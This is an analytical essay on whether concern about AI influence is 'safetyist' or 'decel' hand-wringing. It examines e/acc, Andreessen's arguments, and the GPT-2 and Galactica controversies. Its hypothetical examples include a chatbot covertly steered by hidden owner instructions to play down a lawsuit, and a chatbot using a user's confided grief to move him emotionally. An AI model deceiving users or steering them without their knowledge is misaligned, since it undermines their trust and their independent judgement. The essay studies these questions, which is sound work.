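# Is worry about AI influence "safetyist" or "decel" hand-wringing? The accusation and the debate over it

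## What do "safetyist" and "decel" mean, and what AI influence is in dispute?

AI influence is the power of AI systems, or of the people who control them, to change what other people believe, say and discuss. It became a public issue after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers, officials and campaigners warned that such programs could fill public debate with propaganda, talk users into things, or let a single company slant what millions of people read. Many technologists think these warnings are exaggerated. Some call the people who give them "safetyists", "doomers" or "decels", accusing them of wanting to hold back a useful technology out of fear or a wish to control it.

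### Safetyism, from the campus to AI

Pamela Paresky coined "safetyism", and Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt made it famous in their 2018 book about American universities, *The Coddling of the American Mind*. Their shorter piece, *The Safety Police*, defines it as a culture in which safety has become a "sacred value", which people will not trade against anything else, however unlikely or trivial the danger. Lukianoff and Haidt were describing campuses where students shouted down visiting speakers and judged speech by whether it was safe. They also thought the protection backfired, because shielded children grow fragile and adults who notice this shield them more. They compared this to peanut allergy, where keeping children away from peanuts turned out to be a main cause.

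Under this definition, someone can support a burdensome precaution against a serious danger without being a safetyist, as long as they can say when its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. Calling someone in the AI debate a safetyist in this strict sense therefore requires showing that they refuse to consider trade-offs at all, which is harder than showing that they weigh them differently.

By April 2023, the word was being applied to AI. In *Against Safetyism*, an essay for the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, Hobart and Huber (2023) used it for predictions that AI will escape human control and destroy humanity. The opening, excerpted by RealClearBooks (2023), lists assumptions they find questionable, including that engineers cannot build safety measures into these systems and that a superintelligent machine would invariably turn evil. In a passage from their 2024 book *Boom*, quoted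 by the blog Cafe Hayek (2025), they argue that Silicon Valley's obsession with "alignment", the work of making AI systems pursue what people want, could itself become an existential risk by badly slowing the field. Like the campus argument, this one holds that protection can backfire, but the harm is lost progress rather than fragile students.

Usage has since loosened. A columnist in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) describes critics who apply the term to any attention to safety, even padded playground equipment and school crossing guards. Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, uses "safetyists" neutrally for researchers and advocates who fear catastrophe from AI, such as the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In an exchange on the newsletter Roots of Progress, one writer declined the label and called safetyism versus anti-safetyism a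 false choice, arguing that much of the safety engineering in nuclear power had been worth doing.

### Decels, doomers and e/acc

"Decel" comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), a loose online movement whose followers want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Two of its founders, who post as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, described its origins in an early 2023 Twitter audio discussion, transcribed by diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). In late-night conversations with at most about twenty listeners, they had bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and had become very worried about AI catastrophe. A friend suggested the name "effective accelerationism" as a jab at the altruists. Jezos announced it in a May 2022 tweet that he has admitted was a bit of a joke,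 according to *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay by Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google.

The theory behind the joke is set out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). The *Notes* start from physics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that capture energy and use it up, and that life and intelligence are such forms. Companies and states compete for resources in the same way, on this account, so capitalism is itself a kind of intelligence that moves resources to wherever they prove useful. The *Notes* then cite a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to say that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness, so more variety means faster adaptation. On this view, regulators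 work from crude models of a system too chaotic to steer and mostly reduce its variety, so it is better to let the market find out what a new technology is good for.

In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, a 2024 report for The Independent, Dodds describes the physics as contested. The step from biology to markets is shaky too. Fisher's theorem is about inherited fitness, and even if it held for companies, it would predict only that the companies best at surviving multiply, not that their customers end up better off. A reader made roughly this complaint under the *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because the patient's death is the "will of the universe".

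"Decel" is short for "decelerationist". In its ordinary sense, according to Fortune (2023), it means anyone e/acc's followers think is hindering progress, especially people who want to slow AI for safety's sake. Asparouhova found it used more broadly for anyone passive and overcautious about the future, including comfortable employees of big technology companies. In the diyhpl.us discussion, Jezos said that slowing things down and seeking control are the same goal, because a slow and uniform system is easier to govern from the top. People who use the word may therefore be accusing someone of timidity or of seeking power, and often of both.

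"Doomer" is older. In the online slang of the 2010s it meant someone with a bleak view of everything from overpopulation to nuclear war, and the e/acc circle narrowed it to people who expect AI to end in disaster. Opponents apply both labels, and few of the people labelled would choose them. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a hostile account of the movement, describes "doomers" and "decels" as names for people who raise risks that e/acc's followers prefer to brush aside. The labels also don't depend on whether someone works on safety. The New Atlantis reports that Bayeslord has insisted e/acc's followers are happy for people to work on alignment, which he regards as reliability engineering, and that he just wants the "apocalyptoids and the power hungry" to lose.

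### Four things that "AI influence" can mean

Suppose a man who wants to stop a wind farm asks a chatbot for two hundred objections, each in the voice of a different local resident, and posts them under invented names on the county's consultation page. This is AI propaganda. The man chose the message and hid that he was behind it, and the chatbot only made the writing easier. The officials who read the objections never talk to a chatbot. Organised and usually concealed campaigns to shift opinion are called influence operations, and they are far older than AI. It is an open question whether easily produced text makes them more effective.

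Chatbot persuasion happens in conversation. Suppose a woman who is undecided about rent control asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure. She raises an objection, the chatbot answers it, and after ten minutes she leans towards voting no. This can happen without anyone planning it. She knows she is talking to a machine and can argue back, but unlike a leaflet, the chatbot can respond to what she has just typed.

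Another kind of influence is owner steering, in which the company that runs the chatbot shapes its answers through training or through standing instructions that users do not see. For example, the company might add a line telling the chatbot to play down a lawsuit against the company. A student writing an essay and a pensioner curious about the news would both get the milder version if they asked about the case. The chatbot does not need to be especially eloquent, because most of the effect comes from changing the answer for everybody who asks, while each person sees only their own conversation.

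The last kind of influence is a gradual drift in how people write and think, which no one intends. Suppose everyone in an office uses the same assistant to polish their emails, then their letters to the council, then a speech for a colleague's retirement. A couple of years later, their prose sounds alike, and perhaps they also raise the same points in the same order, because the assistant suggested them. This drift is the hardest of the four kinds to measure, and so the easiest to exaggerate or dismiss.

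The remedies have little in common. Better detection of fake accounts would catch the man with the wind farm but not the hidden line about the lawsuit. Requiring companies to publish their standing instructions might expose that line, but it wouldn't stop the drift in the office.

### Taking one worry seriously and not another

Because the four work so differently, a person can consistently worry about one and not another. Beff Jezos, for example, has spent years ridiculing AI safety, yet in the diyhpl.us discussion he warned against letting "doomercel people" run search engines, social media or ChatGPT, since that would give them "the keys to control the flow of information". Another speaker, Amjad, complained that "overlords" who control that flow were harming everyone. Both were expressing strong worry about owner steering. Jezos also thinks that culture can and should be engineered. In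 AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he says that memes affect what people buy and vote for, and that he started the movement partly for this reason. He plainly believes in influence but objects to the people he expects to wield it.

Fear of human extinction is a separate worry, based on a prediction about machines that are more capable than people, act on their own and can't be stopped. None of the four examples above requires such a machine. The wind farm case needs only software that writes passable English. A person may find talk of extinction absurd and still object to the hidden line about the lawsuit, or may fear extinction and consider propaganda a minor nuisance.

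Several groups hold mixed positions of this kind. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take AI's short-term and long-term risks seriously but fault the extreme stories about superintelligence for weak analysis. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects both utopian and dystopian visions and treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. The philosopher Émile Torres told Dodds that the quarrel between e/acc and the effective altruists is "a family dispute" that leaves out AI ethicists' questions, such as those about bias and discrimination. The Texas Public Radio guide accordingly lists AI ethics separately from the safetyists.

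In practice, people use the labels without making these distinctions. In an introductory note to Hobart and Huber's essay, Mike Solana of Pirate Wires granted that concern about AI is generally justified, but then dismissed as safetyism, in one sentence, "chatbots breaking up your marriage", racist computers and the firebombing of data centres. The first is chatbot persuasion, the second is a matter for AI ethics, and the third is an extreme response to fear of extinction. People worried about AI had done some of the mixing themselves. Asparouhova notes that after ChatGPT's success the safetyists gained new allies, such as Tristan Harris, a former Google employee known for criticising social media. The investor Marc Andreessen responded to both kinds of fear in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, and Vice President JD Vance did not separate them either when he attacked "hand-wringing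 about safety" in 2025.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes a deliberately broad use of "safety" that covers every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, with each effort judged on its merits. That use is reasonable, but it doesn't support a verdict on the whole group. A poor argument about extinction does not weaken a good one about steering by an AI's owners, and the reverse is also true.

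Worry about AI influence has one link to the original idea of safetyism that worry about extinction lacks. Lukianoff and Haidt were writing about people who treat words as dangerous, and worry about AI influence concerns what words do to readers. But the campus dispute was largely about speech that upsets people, while a reader misled by a chatbot may feel perfectly comfortable.

### Persuasion and manipulation

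Persuasion here means changing a person's attitude or action through communication, honest or dishonest. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgement. Winning someone over with a false claim is therefore both, while doing so with a sound argument is only persuasion. Both definitions depend on how the influence works rather than on intention, which makes them easier to apply to chatbots, since it is unclear whether they intend anything.

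Many cases fall in between. For example, a smoker might tell a chatbot that his father died of lung cancer and that he has a four-year-old daughter. Weeks later, he asks it whether quitting is worth it at his age. The chatbot gives him the medical facts and then invites him to picture his daughter at his funeral, and he throws his cigarettes away.

Every statement in the reply was true, and his daughter's loss is a real reason to stop, arguably the best one he has, so someone who tests for deception will call this honest persuasion. Someone who asks whether the reply bypassed his judgement may disagree, because the program mentioned the funeral for its emotional force and he did not know it had chosen that detail using something he confided long ago. A third person would ask whether he would mind if he found out, and perhaps he would be grateful.

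An insurer's chatbot could use the same funeral to sell the man a policy when he asks about life cover, and the policy may even suit him. Most people will like this much less, although the technique is identical and the chatbot again says nothing false. If their verdict changes, they were judging the purpose as well as the method, but the definition of manipulation mentions only the method.

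## What is the argument that worry about AI influence is excessive?

The fullest statement of the case is *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). It responds to five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality crippling, and help bad people do bad things. Andreessen told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023). Thompson mostly agrees with Andreessen, but in his introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he said he had pushed Andreessen to flesh out some of the arguments and conceded that the result might not satisfy everyone.

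Worry about AI influence falls under the fear that AI will ruin society. In the a16z essay Andreessen sums up that fear as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will." His answer is scattered over several parts of the essay. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Every important new technology sets off a moral panic, an irrational fear that spreads through society, and AI has set off another one.
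2. Sincere reformers ("Baptists") give cover to self-interested people ("Bootleggers"), who end up with the rules they want.
3. The reformers want AI to follow "human values", but people disagree about values, so in practice a small group would impose its own.
4. Any system for restricting speech keeps expanding, however modest it is at the start.
5. AI will probably run so much of the world that whoever restricts its output will have enormous power.

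He concludes that control over what AI may produce is a worse danger than the harmful output it is supposed to prevent.

Andreessen's points about panics and Bootleggers are reasons to distrust the people raising the alarm, and his points about values, expansion and power are objections to what they want to do. He never argues that AI is bad at changing minds, which would be the most direct way to show that the worry is excessive.

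### Moral panics

Andreessen lists electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as technologies that caused panics, and refers readers to Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old warnings about new inventions. He also admits that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to be concerned about. So these past panics give us at most a reason to start out sceptical, and can't show that any particular warning is wrong.

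How sceptical we should be of new warnings depends on what share of past ones turned out to be false, which we can't learn from a collection of foolish warnings alone. In margin notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. Suppose the archive held three hundred silly warnings. We could reasonably ignore most new warnings if people had made only ten sensible ones over the same period, but that would be foolish if they had made three thousand.

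Andreessen's own examples are mixed. His later manifesto names car crashes among the common causes of death that AI could fix, so anyone who warned that cars would kill many people had a point. Radio is a closer comparison to AI influence. A person who predicted in 1930 that dictators would use it to bring propaganda into every home would have been right, but that wouldn't have justified banning radio.

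Andreessen has a better objection when he says that people who fear extinction from AI offer no testable hypothesis. That objection has much less force against worry about influence, because researchers can have people talk to a chatbot and measure whether their opinions change.

### Baptists and Bootleggers

The names come from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Devout Christians supported the ban because they thought alcohol was destroying the country's morals, and bootleggers got rich by selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe it threatens humanity. The Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and from competitors that give away open-source software.

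Regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the firms it is meant to restrain, is a reasonable worry. Suppose a law required every chatbot to pass an expensive test for misinformation. A large company would hire fifty people to deal with it, while a startup with three employees might have to close. The large company would therefore have a reason to support the law, whatever it thought of misinformation.

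The essay's evidence is thin, though. Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking reform, after which the biggest banks became much bigger. This suggests that the law failed to shrink them, but it doesn't show that the law made them grow.

He also says that Bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". In that case capture is a problem with the remedy and has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Someone who accepts this premise should want simple rules that small firms can afford to follow.

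The Bootlegger argument also fits some worries about influence better than others. For example, a rule that companies must publish the standing instructions they give their chatbots would cost a startup almost nothing. It would most hurt companies with something embarrassing in their instructions, so it is hard to see who the Bootlegger would be.

### When does motive matter?

Andreessen says that, in addition to chief executives, anyone who gets a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger, and that professional AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers". Jacobs followed the link in Andreessen's remark about universities and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. On a definition this broad, anyone who studies the risks of AI for a living and finds one is a Bootlegger. That would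 leave only amateurs to raise the alarm, and their lack of expertise would be a good reason to ignore them.

A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true, because we can often check the claim ourselves. Suppose a man selling burglar alarms tells you that your back door doesn't lock. He wants your money, but you can try the handle. His motive matters more if he says there have been break-ins on your street and you have no way to find out, because he would probably have said the same thing if there had been none.

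Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that burglars are active nearby. If the salesman would give the same warning whether or not it was true, you learn nothing from it, and your estimate should stay at 20%. It shouldn't fall just because he has a motive to warn you. If the warning comes instead from a nervous neighbour, who would give it 90% of the time if there were burglars and 30% of the time if there weren't, your estimate should rise to about 43%, because 0.2 × 0.9 is 0.18, 0.8 × 0.3 is 0.24, and 0.18 is about 43% of the total.

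The claim about motive can be tested. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) does this for the fear of extinction by asking whether people without a stake in AI companies share the concern, and whether company leaders had it before they had companies. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. He also points to a discussion of the risk in 2013, before the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic existed, that involved Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

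This is decent evidence against the idea that executives invented the fear to sell products or get favourable laws. None of it concerns influence, so someone would have to ask the same two questions about the people who worry about propaganda or slanted chatbots. Andreessen could still discount academics because they want grants, but he would need to show that the grants go to people who give alarming answers.

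Accelerationists' motives can be questioned too. Andreessen ends his essay by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many AI builders as they can. The blog Disconnect answered that the same firm had been one of the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency and now needed a new story. People outside the accelerationist camp also distrust AI executives' talk of safety. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is holding back its own models. If a financial interest were enough to disqualify a speaker, it would disqualify both Amodei and Andreessen.

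After several paragraphs on Bootleggers, Andreessen says that impugning people's motives "isn't sufficient" and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits.

### Whose values?

Andreessen thinks the term "AI alignment" reveals what the worry is really about. AI is supposed to be aligned with human values, and he asks, "Whose human values?" He believes the people who want to align AI come mostly from a narrow American coastal elite, and he tells readers who belong to it that most people in the world don't share their ideology.

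As support, he claims in the a16z essay that "AI safety" was the term used by people who feared AI would literally kill us, and that it recently gave way to "AI alignment", used by people worried about harms to society. He is wrong about "alignment". Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and Alexander quotes him as later giving a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. So a prominent person who feared catastrophe was using the word two years before Andreessen's essay. People with that fear also kept using it afterwards. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%, as the libertarian magazine Reason reported.

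The mistake is understandable, because companies use similar training methods to stop a chatbot from insulting people and to stop it from deceiving them, and they may call both "alignment". A user who sees a chatbot refuse to joke about one politician and then joke about another won't see the refusal as part of an effort to protect humanity from extinction.

"Whose values?" is also a good question, whatever the history of the word, but it's a weak argument for leaving AI output alone, because somebody's choices shape the output in any case. If a user asks whether immigration raises crime, a chatbot could give statistics, set out both sides, refuse to answer, or agree with whatever the user already seems to think. The company has to pick one, even if it does so carelessly, by training on whatever text it has and releasing the result. The question of whose values are being imposed therefore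 applies to the company as well as to a regulator.

Andreessen's best available answer is competition. Companies could offer chatbots with different leanings, and people could choose among them, as they do with newspapers. That would be much better than one official set of values. But a chatbot's leaning is harder to detect than a newspaper's, because users can't see its instructions or anyone else's conversations. Competition only solves the problem if people know what they are choosing, so anyone who relies on it has a reason to worry about hidden steering.

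### The slippery slope

In the a16z essay, Andreessen writes that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He says he learned this by watching the fights over social media moderation up close, and he sits on the board of Meta, which owns Facebook. In his account, a platform starts by restricting hate speech, or an obvious falsehood such as "the Pope is dead". Once a system for restricting speech exists, government agencies and activist groups demand that it cover whatever else they dislike.

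Slopes like this do exist, but anyone who predicts one needs several kinds of evidence. They need to show how one restriction makes the next more likely. They need a record that includes rules that stayed the same or were later loosened, because a list of only the rules that expanded will always make expansion look certain. They also need reason to think the later restrictions wouldn't have come anyway. If a government would have pressured Facebook to delete posts about a war even if Facebook had no hate speech policy, the policy didn't cause the deletions.

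Andreessen does explain how one restriction can lead to another. Once a company has hired moderators and written procedures, adding another forbidden topic takes little extra work. He could have made more of the fact that a restriction on speech, unlike a ban on lead paint, may silence the people who would object to the next restriction.

The record he cites is weaker. It covers one decade of social media, and even there he allows for "certain exceptions". He also undermines his claim of "inevitability" by accepting that every country makes some content illegal and that any platform dealing in speech will have some restrictions. He gives child pornography and incitement to violence as examples of what nearly every society forbids. If all frameworks for restricting speech expand forever, the ones he accepts will too, and no restriction is safe to accept. But if some restrictions can stay limited,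 expansion isn't inevitable, and we should be asking which ones do and why.

Elsewhere in the essay, he doesn't seem bothered that the list of banned uses of AI could grow. He says existing laws cover nearly all criminal uses, and that "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use".

The weaker claim that rules against vaguely defined speech tend to expand still holds. "Misinformation" is a much looser category than child pornography, and the people who define it may have political reasons to broaden it. This is a serious objection to letting anyone ban misinformation from chatbots. It applies less to a disclosure rule, which doesn't forbid a chatbot from producing anything.

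### Who should hold the "control layer"?

Andreessen says that AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world", and that the rules for how it operates may matter more than anything ever has. He thinks this is why restricting it is so dangerous.

He has a point about the difference between AI and social media. A Facebook moderator removes something that a person has already written and can post elsewhere. But if most people came to write their letters, complaints and speeches with a chatbot that wouldn't help criticise a certain vaccine policy, many of them would never write the criticism and would just write about something else.

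But this is a worry about AI influence, and a bigger one than most of the people he criticises have expressed. If AI output had little effect on what people think and say, it wouldn't matter much who controlled it. Andreessen can't claim both that power over AI speech may be the most important in history and that concern about AI's power over speech is a panic. His real disagreement is over who should hold that power. He objects to "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" having it, and prefers private companies in a free market.

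He also fears owner steering by China. He calls Chinese dominance of AI the single greatest risk, and describes apps such as TikTok as friendly front ends to the Communist Party's "centralized command and control AI".

A decent argument for preferring companies to governments here is that a law binds every chatbot in the country, while a company's rules bind only its own chatbots, and its customers can leave. This advantage shrinks as the number of companies falls. If three companies answered most of the country's questions, leaving wouldn't help much, and a government could get its way by pressuring only those three.

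Andreessen would also need to compare the two dangers to show that control is worse than the output, but he examines only one. He treats harmful output as a matter of hate speech and misinformation, which leaves out much of what people worry about. He accepts that AI will help criminals and hostile governments, and he suggests using cryptographic signatures, which can prove who made a piece of content, to defend against fake people and videos. That addresses part of the worry about AI propaganda, but he doesn't consider a gradual drift in how people write and think.

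Andreessen predicts that every person will have an AI coach, mentor and therapist with infinite patience and compassion, and that every political leader will have an AI adviser. This would give chatbots many opportunities to talk people into things, but he says nothing about that. Someone who talks to such a program every night about her marriage will probably take its opinions seriously. Jacobs complains that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he lists its benefits and as mere computer code when he dismisses its dangers. A program can be persuasive without having feelings or goals, and if its advice is good enough to improve millions of lives, bad advice from it could presumably damage some.

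### The manifesto's list of enemies

Andreessen (2023) turned the argument into a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, with dozens of sentences that begin "We believe". In a section called "The Enemy", he alleges a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology and life, under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", the "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also lists "speech control and thought control", for which he says people are using George Orwell's *1984* as an instruction manual.

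The entry on the list that bears most directly on influence is "trust and safety", the usual name for the teams that deal with fraud, threats, abuse and fake accounts on online platforms. Their work includes political judgements that a reasonable person could call censorship, but also tasks such as removing people who impersonate banks. The list groups all of this with "de-growth", the idea that economies should stop expanding, without an explanation of what the two have in common.

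Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas and "not bad people", but he also writes that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" if somebody stopped that AI from existing. He names Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Pessimists Archive among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, which ties the manifesto to the e/acc circle.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) was friendlier than most criticism. It said that Andreessen had a powerful argument about the risks of slowing innovation but spoiled it with his list of enemies. It noted that his own firm has a written code of ethics and that Meta has a large trust and safety workforce. It took the quotation marks around the enemies as a sign that Andreessen considers them fine concepts that people have taken too far. That is probably the most charitable reading, but it depends on how far is too far, which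 the manifesto doesn't specify.

The argument was not new. Karpf points out in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* that Louis Rossetto, who is also on the list of patron saints, said much the same in the early days of Wired, the magazine he co-founded. Rossetto accused the media and the government of clinging to power by scaring people away from the internet.

### Later versions

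Other writers with no investment firm behind them have made parts of the case. Matthew Petti, writing for Reason in September 2026, argues that fear of superintelligence is leading would-be regulators, including leaders of the AI industry, to push the technology into the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He also argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would keep the public from understanding AI and building defences against it. This is the Baptists and Bootleggers argument applied to fear of superintelligence rather than to worry about influence. If Petti is right, worry about influence becomes more reasonable, since an unaccountable monopoly could slant its answers and users would have no alternative.

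In a 2026 essay for the Breakthrough Journal, two longtime supporters of technological progress, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, call the concept of misalignment incoherent. They argue that people call a model misaligned both when it follows instructions to make a bioweapon and when it breaks the rules to solve a problem. They add that there is no single human will for AI to align with. Andreessen raises the same question about values, but they use it against predictions of extinction. They worry more about governments and criminals misusing AI, and the catastrophes they find plausible involve things like nuclear and biological weapons. Their argument doesn't bear on whether AI can shape opinion.

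The version of this argument that deals directly with influence is also the most partisan. Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* describes AI safety as "narrative control" and the safeguards in chatbots as "automated censorship" on behalf of progressive politics. Dossier's companion piece, *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, grants that most of the people it attacks are sincere but says the real fight is over who gets to control America's AI future.

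Dossier's main evidence is a set of questions that readers can ask a chatbot themselves, on subjects such as climate change, voter identification laws and gender identity. A few refusals don't show that a company is enforcing an ideology, because the chatbot might be just as evasive about questions from the other political side. A fair test would repeatedly ask matched questions from left and right and compare the answers. If the answers consistently leaned one way, Dossier would have found a real case of AI influence, and it would be odd to call people safetyists for worrying about it.

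## How was the accusation used in the AI industry and online?

The accusation is older than the labels "safetyist" and "decel". In 2019, three years before "effective accelerationism" was named, AI researchers accused OpenAI of frightening the public about machine-written fake news.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or more, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses of such programs, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and faked social media posts. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version, which it called an experiment, and said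 it wasn't sure the decision was right.

This was mostly worry about AI propaganda. OpenAI didn't suggest that GPT-2 might escape anyone's control.

Academics who study language processing reacted mostly negatively, according to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get publicity. The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using "too dangerous to release" as clickbait, according to a blog post copied by Zeus News. On 19 February, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked in a tweet, "Should we stop making babies then?", since every new human could also spread fake news and influence people.

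LeCun's joke implies that a machine that writes lies adds nothing new, because people can already write them. But OpenAI was worried about how much less time and effort a machine would need. A person takes about twenty years to grow up and then has to write each post by hand, while a program can write thousands in a day. LeCun would have had a better argument if he had said that propagandists were never short of text and struggle instead to get anybody to read and believe it.

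Another researcher, Matt Gardner, complained that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement but no researchers that he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had already said on 15 February, the day after the announcement, that part of the idea was to start a conversation about how to judge such risks. The Next Web, which collected these tweets, thought OpenAI had manipulated the press, intentionally or not, by sending reporters an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing text generators in general. The press then ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, though OpenAI's position was that it didn't know whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

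OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model nine months after announcing it. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of its partners, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism or anarchism. In a survey by Cornell, another partner, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version.

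Holding back the full GPT-2 model probably prevented very little if nobody was misusing the next largest version, which was already public and which people found almost as convincing. That weakens one defense OpenAI's supporters could make, that nobody had misused the full model because the public didn't have it. I think the critics were mostly right about GPT-2. That doesn't settle what a much better writing program could do, and OpenAI had said from the start that its concern was with where the technology was heading.

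Clark later conceded part of the criticism. In a 2024 essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he wrote that well-informed forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now.

### Galactica and the "fabric of society"

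On 15 November 2022, Meta, formerly Facebook, unveiled Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers. Meta promoted it as a tool that could summarise research, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon found that it made up papers, sometimes crediting them to real scientists, and that it wrote about made-up subjects, such as the history of bears in space, as readily as real ones, such as proteins. Meta took down the public demo on 17 November.

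The critics here were also worried about influence, both from what Galactica would tell people and from what its owner had stopped it from telling them. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, told his followers that Galactica's errors "sounded right and authoritative" and that it could start an era of "deep scientific fakes". Vice, which reported his thread, also quoted a computer scientist who had found that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of an automatic filter.

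After Meta took the demo down, LeCun tweeted angrily, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, answered that Meta had chosen to remove the demo and could hardly blame outsiders for criticising something it had asked them to try.

LeCun replied in the comments that the small team behind Galactica had been so upset by the reaction that they withdrew it themselves, and that some critics had accused his colleagues of bad intentions. He objected especially to people who asked for text on the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass, and then announced that Galactica would destroy society. He compared this to banning kitchen knives because you can stab people with them. Gelman answered that trying nasty prompts is a normal way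 to find weaknesses, and that some people would like to flood the internet with antisemitic articles. He added that he had no idea whether the good from such tools would outweigh the bad.

The knife comparison is a fair reply to someone who asks for an antisemitic article and gets one, because he knows what he asked for. It doesn't answer Black's objection, because a fault in Galactica may give a student a reference to a paper that doesn't exist even when she uses it exactly as Meta intended, to find sources for an essay.

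Meta's account later moved closer to the critics' view. Joelle Pineau, its vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat a year later that the company had pulled the Galactica demo so that people wouldn't be misled into using it, and that the gap between what people expected and what the research could do was too big. She also said Galactica made things up less than other models.

LeCun still had reason to complain that the reaction to Galactica was disproportionate. Two weeks after Meta took it offline, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI had at least warned people about the problem in its announcement. When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, it required researchers to apply for access through a form. Asked why, LeCun said that after Galactica people had "told us this was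 going to destroy the fabric of society". On his account, alarm about misinformation had made Meta less open with its research. The form did little to restrict access because somebody leaked the model about a week later.

### "The AI Dilemma" and Harari's warning

In April 2023, the social media critic Tristan Harris released a video, "The AI Dilemma", in which he and Aza Raskin warned of armies of AIs "pointed at our brains". In an earlier op-ed for The New York Times, the two and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that AI could "rapidly eat the whole human culture".

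Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* called this moral panic. It compared the video with *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which Harris had given similar warnings about social media, and said that both credited a technology with "godlike power over people". Much of the article is about extinction. Harris had claimed that half of more than 700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or that people would lose control of it with similar results. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 answered the question about losing control, and 81 of those gave a figure of 10% or more. Harris was therefore about right on the share but greatly overstated the number of people. A bigger problem is that only 17% of the researchers contacted had replied to the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to reply.

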